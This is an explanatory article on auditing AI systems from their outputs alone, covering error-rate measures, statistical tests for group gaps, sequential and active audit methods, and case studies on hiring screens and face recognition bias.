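# Auditing AI systems from their outputs: what error rates show about bias against language and community groups

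## What is an output-only audit, and what counts as an error?

An output-only audit examines an AI system through its inputs and outputs alone, without using its code, training data or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Most of the literature calls this a black-box audit. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to screen job applicants, score borrowers, transcribe speech and check official records. The people affected can rarely inspect the software, but they can often collect its results. With enough results, an auditor can estimate how often the system is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about one group, such as speakers of a minority language, than about everyone else.

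Outsiders usually have to audit an AI system from its outputs alone. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a company's own staff typically have full access to its system, regulators and trusted outside auditors can see at least some of its internals, and independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users can see only inputs and outputs. Regulators may have less access than this suggests. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an external regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of an investigator with only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour.

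### From landlords to algorithms

Output-only auditing predates AI systems. In the 1940s, activists began visiting housing providers to check whether they treated people of colour equally. A landlord's reasons are about as hard to inspect as a company's program, so the testers varied the applicant and recorded the answer. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, traces how this grew into a research method. In 1969, two British researchers adapted it for use by post, answering 128 job advertisements with 256 applications to compare matched British-born white and immigrant candidates. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for 3,264 in-person tests across 40 metropolitan areas, which found that agents treated Black home-seekers worse on housing availability and terms.

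Many of these studies were paired tests, in which researchers submit the same case twice and change only a group signal. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, recounts the best-known example. The résumés were identical except for the name, and White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Researchers don't have to judge who deserved the job, because the finding is that equal applications got different replies.

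Audits began to target computer systems around 2010. In their 2026 course slides, *AI Auditing*, Head and Metaxa cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed adapting the housing tests to online platforms in general. They noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually has a single target, which may make decisions about a very large share of the population.

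### What the auditor gets to see

Output-only audits differ in how much they let the auditor do. In the most favourable case, the auditor chooses the inputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve the term "black-box access" for this case and compare it to crash-testing a car, where the tester cannot take the engine apart but decides what the car hits. This lets the auditor try cases that have not come up yet, including before the system is in use.

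Often the auditor only receives records of what the system has already done, such as a published list of the people it flagged. These records have the advantage of describing real people, but the auditor cannot hold anything constant, and Sandvig and colleagues warn that this makes causes hard to infer. If poorer users get worse search results, the ranking may be the cause, or those users may have typed different searches. The records also cover only the people the system processed, so a small community may barely appear in them.

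New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The rules call for "historical data", meaning records of actual use, and allow invented "test data" only where there are too few records for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't explain how to construct the test cases, and that different constructions could produce very different results.

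An audit also depends on whether the auditor sees scores or only final decisions. Suppose a program scores people from 0 to 1 and flags everyone above 0.70. Someone who sees only the flags cannot tell a person at 0.71 from a person at 0.99. *Testing discrimination in practice* explains how this affects lending. A bank can take all applicants to whom it gave the same predicted risk and check whether men and women among them defaulted equally often. An outsider who sees only approvals can compare default rates only among approved borrowers, and that comparison can mislead. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a risk below 10%, and most approved women have a risk near 2% while most approved men have a risk near 8%. The women will default less often, which could make it look as if the bank held them to a stricter standard even though the cut-off was 10% for everybody.

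Deeper forms of access give auditors more than a system's outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes grey-box access (a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer), white-box access (the weights and the model's internal activity) and "outside-the-box" access (source code, training data, documents and logs). *AI Forensics* instead counts logs as grey-box access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats test results as one of several types of evidence an audit may use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) holds that a rigorous audit needs the deeper forms of access, whereas Cen and Alur regard output access as the necessary minimum.

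Reading a system's code is not necessarily easier than testing its outputs. Sandvig and colleagues note that even after the discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of it did. An important tactic in the dispute was to feed data into the code and look at the results.

### Right and wrong flags

To count errors, an auditor needs the true answer for each case. In an invented example, an election office runs a program over a roll of 10,000 people to find those who are no longer eligible to vote there, for instance because they have moved away. Of the 10,000, 500 are in fact ineligible. The program is right when it flags an ineligible person or leaves an eligible one unflagged, and wrong when it flags an eligible person or misses an ineligible one.

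| | Truly ineligible | Truly eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the person | 400 (right flag) | 380 (wrong flag) | 780 |
| Program passes the person | 100 (wrong pass) | 9,120 (right pass) | 9,220 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Every rate in common use comes from dividing one number in this table by another:

- The **base rate** is the share of people who truly have the property the program looks for: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
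- The **flag rate** is the share of all people whom the program flags, rightly or wrongly: 780 of 10,000, or 7.8%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share flagged among people who should not be: 380 of 9,500, or 4%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share missed among people who should be flagged: 100 of 500, or 20%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 400 of 780, or about 51%.

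Most confusion about these figures comes from using different denominators. The 380 people wrongly flagged are 4% of eligible voters and 49% of the people on the flagged list. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but an official defending the program will probably quote the first and a critic the second.

The overall error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake, is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%. That is only slightly lower than the 5% error rate of a program that flags nobody, which would miss all 500 ineligible people but make no other mistakes.

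### Why a gap in flags is not a gap in errors

The flag-rate gap is the difference in flag rates between two groups. An auditor can compute it knowing only each person's group and the program's output. An error-rate gap is the difference in the groups' false positive or false negative rates. Computing it also requires true answers, which may arrive late or never. Either gap can exist without the other. The example below shows the same program in three districts of 10,000 people each.

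| District | Truly ineligible | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flag rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 400 | 380 | 7.8% | 4% | 20% |
| South | 2,000 | 1,600 | 320 | 19.2% | 4% | 20% |
| East | 500 | 100 | 680 | 7.8% | 7.2% | 80% |

South's flag rate is well over twice North's, but eligible voters have the same 4% risk of being wrongly flagged in both. South has more outdated entries, perhaps because nobody has cleaned its roll for years. East has the same flag rate as North, but the program is nearly useless there because it misses four in five of the people it should find and wrongly flags nearly twice as many eligible voters as in North.

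The reason is visible in the formula that ties the rates together:

flag rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For North this gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.078. A change in any of the three quantities on the right changes the flag rate, so a flag-rate gap alone is not enough to tell which of them differs. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it is 51% in North and 83% in South even though the program makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both.

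A large gap in flag rates is still a strong reason to look further when there is no good reason to expect different base rates. But much official auditing stops at comparing these kinds of rates. The New York rules require selection rates, scoring rates, median scores and ratios between groups, none of which are error rates. An employer can publish everything the rules require without revealing whether the tool turned away good candidates, or which groups they came from.

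### What the output claims

The count of errors also depends on what we take the output to mean. Suppose the program that produced North's 780 flags compares each entry with an older roll and flags mismatches. Two clerks transliterated a woman's surname differently, so its spelling today doesn't match the one from 2002, and the program flags her. The flag is correct if it means that her record is inconsistent, but it is an error if it means that she is ineligible.

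If 760 of the 780 flagged records contain a mismatch, the program has a precision of 97% as a detector of inconsistent records. The same flags on the same roll give it a precision of 51% as a detector of ineligible people.

Head and Metaxa's slides give a health-care example with the same structure. US hospitals used a program that gave patients risk scores to guide decisions about their care. A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the program used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Such a score may predict spending accurately and still be wrong about how ill patients are.

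An auditor has to decide what a flag means before counting errors. The operator's description may not be the best guide, and it seems safer to look at what happens to the people flagged. If a flag only prompts a clerk to correct a spelling, "inconsistent record" is a fair reading. If people lose their vote unless they produce documents, the office is treating the flag as evidence of ineligibility, and the auditor should score it on that basis.

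An auditor also has to choose where the system ends. Suppose clerks in North review all 780 flags and clear 300 of the 380 eligible voters who were flagged. The program's false positive rate is still 4%, but the rate for the whole procedure is 80 in 9,500, or 0.8%. Cen and Alur observe that the New York rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the hiring tool alone, the full decision process around it or some part of that process. Either figure is legitimate if the auditor states which one it is.

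### What an average hides

Even a correct error rate for a clearly stated claim describes only the population as a whole. If a system makes 2,000 errors across 100,000 people, 90,000 in group A and 10,000 in group B, its overall error rate is 2%.

| | Errors in A (90,000 people) | Errors in B (10,000 people) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1,800 (2%) | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Concentrated on B | 900 (1%) | 1,100 (11%) | 2,000 (2%) |

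In the concentrated case, a member of B is eleven times as likely as a member of A to suffer an error, and B, with a tenth of the people, bears 55% of the mistakes. The overall error rate is still 2%. It is a weighted average, 0.9 times A's rate plus 0.1 times B's, so it depends mostly on A's rate. A 2% average is compatible with any error rate in B from zero to 20%, and with even higher rates in smaller groups. In a population of this size, the system could be wrong about every member of a community of 2,000 and still be 98% accurate overall.

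A drop in the overall error rate can be just as misleading. If engineers halve the errors in group A, from 900 to 450, the overall rate falls from 2% to 1.55%, but group B's error rate stays the same.

This has happened in language detection. Language detection programs score so well on standard benchmarks that many people consider the task more or less solved. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a 2016 study of how one widely used tool, langid.py, handled tweets. The tool wrongly classed 7.6% of tweets in "White-aligned" English as not English, compared with 13.2% of tweets in African-American English. In a sample with nine White-aligned tweets for every African-American one, the overall error rate would be about 8.2%, only slightly above the rate for White-aligned tweets.

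## How can an auditor tell whether errors are random or concentrated on a group?

If a program wrongly flags 1% of one language group and 2% of another, the second group may face a higher risk, or the gap may be due to chance in which records the auditor collected. To test this, the auditor usually starts with the null hypothesis that the program's underlying error rate is the same in both groups, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the auditor by convention rejects the null hypothesis and calls the gap statistically significant.

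### A test worked by hand

Suppose an auditor of the invented election program has the records of 4,000 eligible voters. Of the 3,000 who speak the majority language, the program wrongly flagged 30, or 1%. Of the 1,000 who speak a minority language, it wrongly flagged 20, or 2%.

If the null hypothesis is true, the best estimate of everyone's risk is the pooled rate, 50 in 4,000, or 1.25%. We would then expect about 37 wrong flags among majority speakers and 13 among minority speakers. The standard error measures how much the gap between two such samples typically varies by chance:

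standard error = √(0.0125 × 0.9875 × (1/3,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.00406

The observed gap is 0.01, or 2.46 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time, so the auditor can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level (a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors).

A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. Its standard error no longer assumes equal rates:

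√(0.01 × 0.99/3,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.00479

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.94 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 1.94 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be anything from negligible to nearly two points.

An auditor should report the size of a gap beside its significance, because significance also depends on how many people were sampled. With a million voters in each group, rates of 1.00% and 1.05% differ by 3.5 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 2,000 samples. This is very strong evidence of a small gap, five wrong flags per 10,000 people. If the auditor has only 100 minority speakers and the program wrongly flagged three of them, their rate is triple the majority's. But an exact test, which is more accurate than the standard-error formula for counts this small, puts the probability of so many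 errors by chance at about 9%, so the gap is not significant.

The test also assumes that errors happen independently. If a clerk misread one surname and this caused 12 of the 20 wrong flags, the data contain closer to nine separate mistakes than 20, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Comparing whole batches, such as families or offices, is then safer than comparing individual people.

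### How large a group has to be

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Auditors commonly aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size with true error rates p₁ and p₂, testing at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 cases from each group (7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001). Halving the gap between the rates more than triples that number.

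| False positive rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |

Only people whom the program should not flag count towards these totals. To measure false negative rates, the auditor needs people whom it should flag, and there are usually far fewer of them. Telling a 20% miss rate from a 25% one takes about 1,100 such people per group. If the program should flag 5% of a language community, the data must include about 22,000 of its members to provide that many.

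Collecting more majority speakers can't fully make up for having too few minority speakers. Even with an unlimited number of majority speakers, an auditor would need a little over 1,000 minority speakers to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. With 500 minority speakers, their true error rate would have to reach about 2.7% for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Real audits often have too few people in each group to detect a difference in error rates reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, simulates a five-percentage-point gap between groups in the share of true cases that a model catches. The test detected the gap 73% of the time with 8,000 patients in each group, but only 9% of the time with 500. All 78 subgroups in the accompanying benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients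 without insurance, had 30.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how lopsided outcomes must be for a test to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants, including all three from one village. Chance alone would produce that result one time in eight, and no result for a group of three could be more extreme. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a gap of 15 percentage points. Its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a small group without a significant gap as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how the operator makes decisions.

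An auditor should also be cautious when a sample contains no errors. Suppose an auditor checks 300 cases from a language group and finds none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate near 1% remains plausible. More generally, the upper end of the 95% confidence range after n cases without an error is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 30 cases that is 10%, so the system could still make errors ten times as often for this group as for a majority with a 1% error rate.

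### Searching through many groups

An auditor who doesn't know where the errors fall may test 20 language groups, each at the 5% level. If the system treats all the groups alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who publishes only the worst-looking group will then usually have a statistically significant result, even though the difference is due to chance.

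The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This holds the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probability, for each test, of a gap at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor then reports every group up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. If ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.014, 0.030 and six above 0.2, four groups look significant without correction. Bonferroni's limit of 0.005 leaves one. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, because the third p-value is below its limit of 0.015 but the fourth is above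 its limit of 0.020.

Testing only a few broad groups avoids most false alarms but can miss bias against combined groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly and independently by race (Black or white) and gender. A classifier gives a positive result to all Black men and white women, but to no Black women or white men. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, so checking either attribute alone shows no difference. The same can happen with language and religion, or language and district.

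The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so an auditor soon cannot check every combination. Kearns and colleagues show that the main obstacle is computation. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, provided the groups are not tiny, but no known fast method is guaranteed to find the worst-treated group. Finding that group is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often solve it well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

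The search also needs limits on what counts as a group. If an auditor can define groups after seeing the results, any imperfect system is unfair to "the people it got wrong." Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the search to groups that simple rules on protected attributes can describe. They also weight each group's gap by its share of the population, which keeps chance gaps in tiny groups from dominating. However, this weighting works against small communities, because a 50-point gap for 1% of the population counts only as much as a half-point gap for everyone.

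In practice, common methods for making models fair often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes, according to a follow-up study by Kearns and colleagues described in the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

### Guarantees for many groups at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) describes a way to search many overlapping groups and still know how far to trust the results. An auditor needs only the system's outputs, the true answers and the group attributes for a sample of cases that the developers did not use in training. The method treats certifying that a group's gap is acceptably small and flagging groups whose gap is too large as separate tasks.

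Certification relies on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap for every group. The auditor then scales each group's deviation from its original gap, so that tiny groups don't dominate, and records the largest. Repeating this several hundred times shows how far off the worst estimate tends to be. A margin of error based on that worst case holds for all groups at once, so the auditor can single out any group afterwards without invalidating the result.

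To flag groups, an auditor uses the bootstrap to compute a p-value for each group, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which to report. Cherian and Candès argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate, so a weaker statistical guarantee is enough for flagging than for certification.

One audit examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for African-American defendants. The new audit compared combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average. It limited the expected share of wrongly flagged groups to 10%. It flagged younger African-American defendants, but also nearly every group under 25, so a comparison by race alone had missed part of the pattern.

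The guarantees hold only for large samples and assume the audit records are a random sample of the relevant population. In one simulation, the researchers allowed a 10% chance of issuing any false certificate. The actual rate was 14.5% with 100 records and 9.5% with 1,600. With small samples, the method also misses more of the groups that deserve a certificate. In another simulation, it certified about 15% of those groups from 100 records and 71% from 1,600.

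### Choosing which cases to submit

An auditor who can submit inputs may not need to choose them at random. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, describe a method called BAFA that looks for the most informative cases. It measures how well a system ranks cases for each group: for example, how often it gives a hateful comment a higher score than a harmless one. The target is the difference between two groups on this measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The procedure has five steps:

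1. Submit a small, balanced set of cases and record the system's scores.
2. Train two small language models to imitate those scores. One makes the gap between groups as large as the recorded scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow.
3. Take the range between the two gaps as the remaining uncertainty.
4. Submit the cases on which the two imitations disagree most.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough.

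Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two collections of about 50,000 texts each. The first contained online comments, which they gave to a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. BAFA took 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups took 5,956, about 41 times as many. The second collection contained short biographies, from which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessed each person's occupation, with a gap between men and women of 0.02 to 0.045. Here BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. When the estimate only had to be within 0.05, the difference shrank to 148 queries against 212, and over the first 100 or so queries BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling.

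The second test is probably the better guide to real audits, since few systems are as biased as the first one. Even in that test, the method reduces only the number of queries. It assumes the auditor already has the true answer and group for every text in the collection, which is often the most expensive part of an audit. The researchers also counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, which they could do only because they knew the true gap. A working auditor would have to rely on the range between the two imitations. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating that range as a guarantee when the imitations differ greatly in design from the audited system. Retraining the imitations in each round also takes considerable computing power.

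### Looking at results as they arrive

Auditors often check their results as they go and stop once the answer seems clear. This is a serious mistake with an ordinary test, because someone who recalculates the p-value after every new case is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a company claims that its system is right at least 90% of the time for every sizeable group, and the auditor suspects that for some group the figure is 80%. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1. A wrong answer is twice as likely if the suspicion is correct (20% instead of 10%), so each wrong answer doubles the money. A right answer is slightly less likely (80% instead of 90%), so each right answer multiplies the money by 0.89. If the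 system is right exactly 90% of the time, the bets on average neither win nor lose money. The chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks the results and whenever they stop. Seven wrong answers in 20 would turn £1 into about £28, enough to reject the company's claim at the 5% level.

The auditor may also move from group to group, following hunches. Zhou and colleagues report that this can give firm conclusions after as few as 20 cases, but the conclusions are narrower. Reaching £20 establishes that at least one sizeable group gets worse service than the company claims. It does not show how much worse, and it may not identify the group. If the system passes, that shows only that this auditor's search found nothing, unless the search was good enough to find any failure that existed.

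Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether a gap between groups exceeds a tolerance, set at five percentage points. After each case, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap below it. The audit stops when the evidence for either is strong enough, or after 4,000 cases. The researchers tested neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, comparing men and women over 20 runs per model.

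How many cases this saves depends on how far the true gap is from the tolerance. When the gap in positive predictions was 17 points, the audits needed about 200 cases and always reached the right answer. When it was nine points, they needed about 2,400, and at least a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. The hardest gap to test was one of 7.5 points in the share of high earners whom the model recognised. The sequential audit reached the right answer in only 20% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, whereas a single test on all 3,362 available high earners was right every time. Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe their stopping limits as practical thresholds without exact guarantees about error rates, so their method lacks the main advantage of the betting approach.

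A regulator may want to monitor several groups or districts continuously. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes ways to combine tests on separate streams of data into one valid test of whether any stream has a problem. If the tests are bets, the auditor can average the winnings. When ten districts each start with £1, the average reaches £20 only when the total reaches £200, so a problem confined to one district takes ten times the usual evidence to detect.

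### Auditing several groups together

An auditor can also compare all the groups within each query. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), a query consists of one person from each group, and the company returns only the differences between its decisions. Four groups give six pairwise comparisons. The auditor starts with a set of possible patterns of differences, submits only combinations of people for which the remaining patterns predict different results, and discards the patterns that turn out wrong. From a surviving pattern, the auditor can estimate the largest gap between any two groups and identify the features that accompany it. Because the company never reveals individual decisions, its model is harder to copy.

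Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS records with two groups, German credit records with four, and a set of student records. After 1,000 queries, the method's estimates were generally much closer to the truth than those from sampling each group directly. When the true model was among the candidates, reconstructing the whole model sometimes did even better, with almost no error.

A query about four groups involves four people, so 1,000 of them are not directly comparable to 1,000 ordinary queries. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the general type of model the company uses and that the company will answer this unusual kind of query. A variant tolerates a company that falsifies fewer than half of its answers. The method measures a gap in flag rates rather than error rates.

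### When the pooled figures pass

What an auditor pools can matter as much as which test they use. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each position, a model scored applicants from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

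They followed US guidance on hiring, under which a group's results call for scrutiny if its selection rate is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. They tested for significance with the two-proportion test from the worked example, first on all applications together, then separately on each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they were testing hundreds of positions.

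| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions failing, uncorrected | Positions failing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

In the pooled figures, every group is comfortably above the four-fifths threshold. When positions are checked individually, about one in ten fails for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding share for Asian applicants is 15%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in the failing positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. The correction removes nearly all the apparent failures for Hispanic applicants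 but leaves most of those for Black and Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that this is roughly what they found. The breakdown by occupation suggests that much of the variation is within fields. The ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in every field except architecture and engineering, so even pooling by field hid the failing positions. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's guidance on hiring audits appears to call for merging data across positions and employers, which would also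 hide failing positions.

The true number of failing positions may be higher, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups and many positions had too few who did to test. The study covers a single company with an unusual screening method, and the researchers don't know how employers used the recommendations. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not count mistaken rejections.

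Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether rejections were concentrated on individuals, which requires no group labels. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each decision were independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the models would have rejected about 3% from all four. The researchers' own calculation, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers, and found a pattern consistent with independent decisions. The two datasets differ in job level, country and type of outcome, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some people may also have been poorly suited to all the jobs they applied for. But when the researchers had 495 of the company's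 models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, at least 52 models recommended each applicant.

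## What have tests with known answers found for faces, speech and writing?

The most direct way to compare error rates is to assemble cases whose true answers and groups the auditor knows, run the system on them, and count its mistakes in each group. Researchers testing face recognition can photograph volunteers, so they know who is in each picture. For speech recognition, people transcribe the recordings by hand. For software that detects AI-written text, researchers can use essays written before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hardly anyone wrote with AI before then, so any flag on those essays counts as a false positive.

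### Faces

The best-known early test is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded each face by skin tone, and submitted the photographs to programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender. Every program had an error rate below 1% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the error rates were 21%, 35% and 35%. This difference is hard to see from the programs' overall accuracy, which was between 88% and 94%.

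Police and border agencies mostly want to recognise who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their gender. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting tests of recognition by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's 2019 report used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. A false positive means matching photographs of two different people, and a false negative means failing to match two photographs of the same person. NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than three.

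The larger gap, in false positives, is also the more worrying one in a police search, because a false positive in a search of a large database puts an innocent person on a list of candidates. A false negative on a phone only means that the user has to try again.

Face recognition programs give each pair of photographs a similarity score and report a match if the score reaches a threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system normally uses one threshold for everybody, because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. If pairs of unrelated women from one group tend to score higher than pairs from another, the same threshold produces more false positives in the first group. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, this can happen when the training data contain too few faces from a group, and better photographs don't fix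 it. False negatives depend much more on photography, such as whether the camera underexposes dark skin.

NIST still runs these tests, and the gaps now vary widely between algorithms. Its slides, updated in December 2025, include three examples. With one algorithm, the false positive rate for women born in East Asia was about 200 times the rate for women born in Eastern Europe. With another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the Eastern European one. With the third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that disparities also persist in NIST's September 2026 results for one-to-one matching, which checks one photograph against another.

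Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database NIST searched. It held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to hit a lookalike. If most false matches are between people of the same group, the difference in numbers accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and leaves a gap of around 60-fold. The database held only about 11,000 West African women, so the measured gap for them is probably too small.

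### The UK police database

UK police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use an algorithm from the company Cognitec. In December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the algorithm, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, plus a group of police cadets under 18. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. In another 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database.

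| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| **True matches found** | | | | | |
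| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether we measure it as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is over 100 times the rate for White people, and the difference is about five percentage points. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about four, but the difference grows to 39 points. Someone could quote only the ratios to argue that the looser threshold is fairer, although it produces far more false positives in every group.

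A strict threshold does not remove the differences either. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the algorithm misses 13% of the Black volunteers who are in the database, compared with 9% of White and 2% of Asian volunteers. These differences are statistically significant.

The ratios at 0.80 are imprecise. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if all the false positives came from a single White volunteer. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points. There is little doubt that a gap exists, because the laboratory calculates that such a difference would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the "100 times" ratio could easily be 30 or 300.

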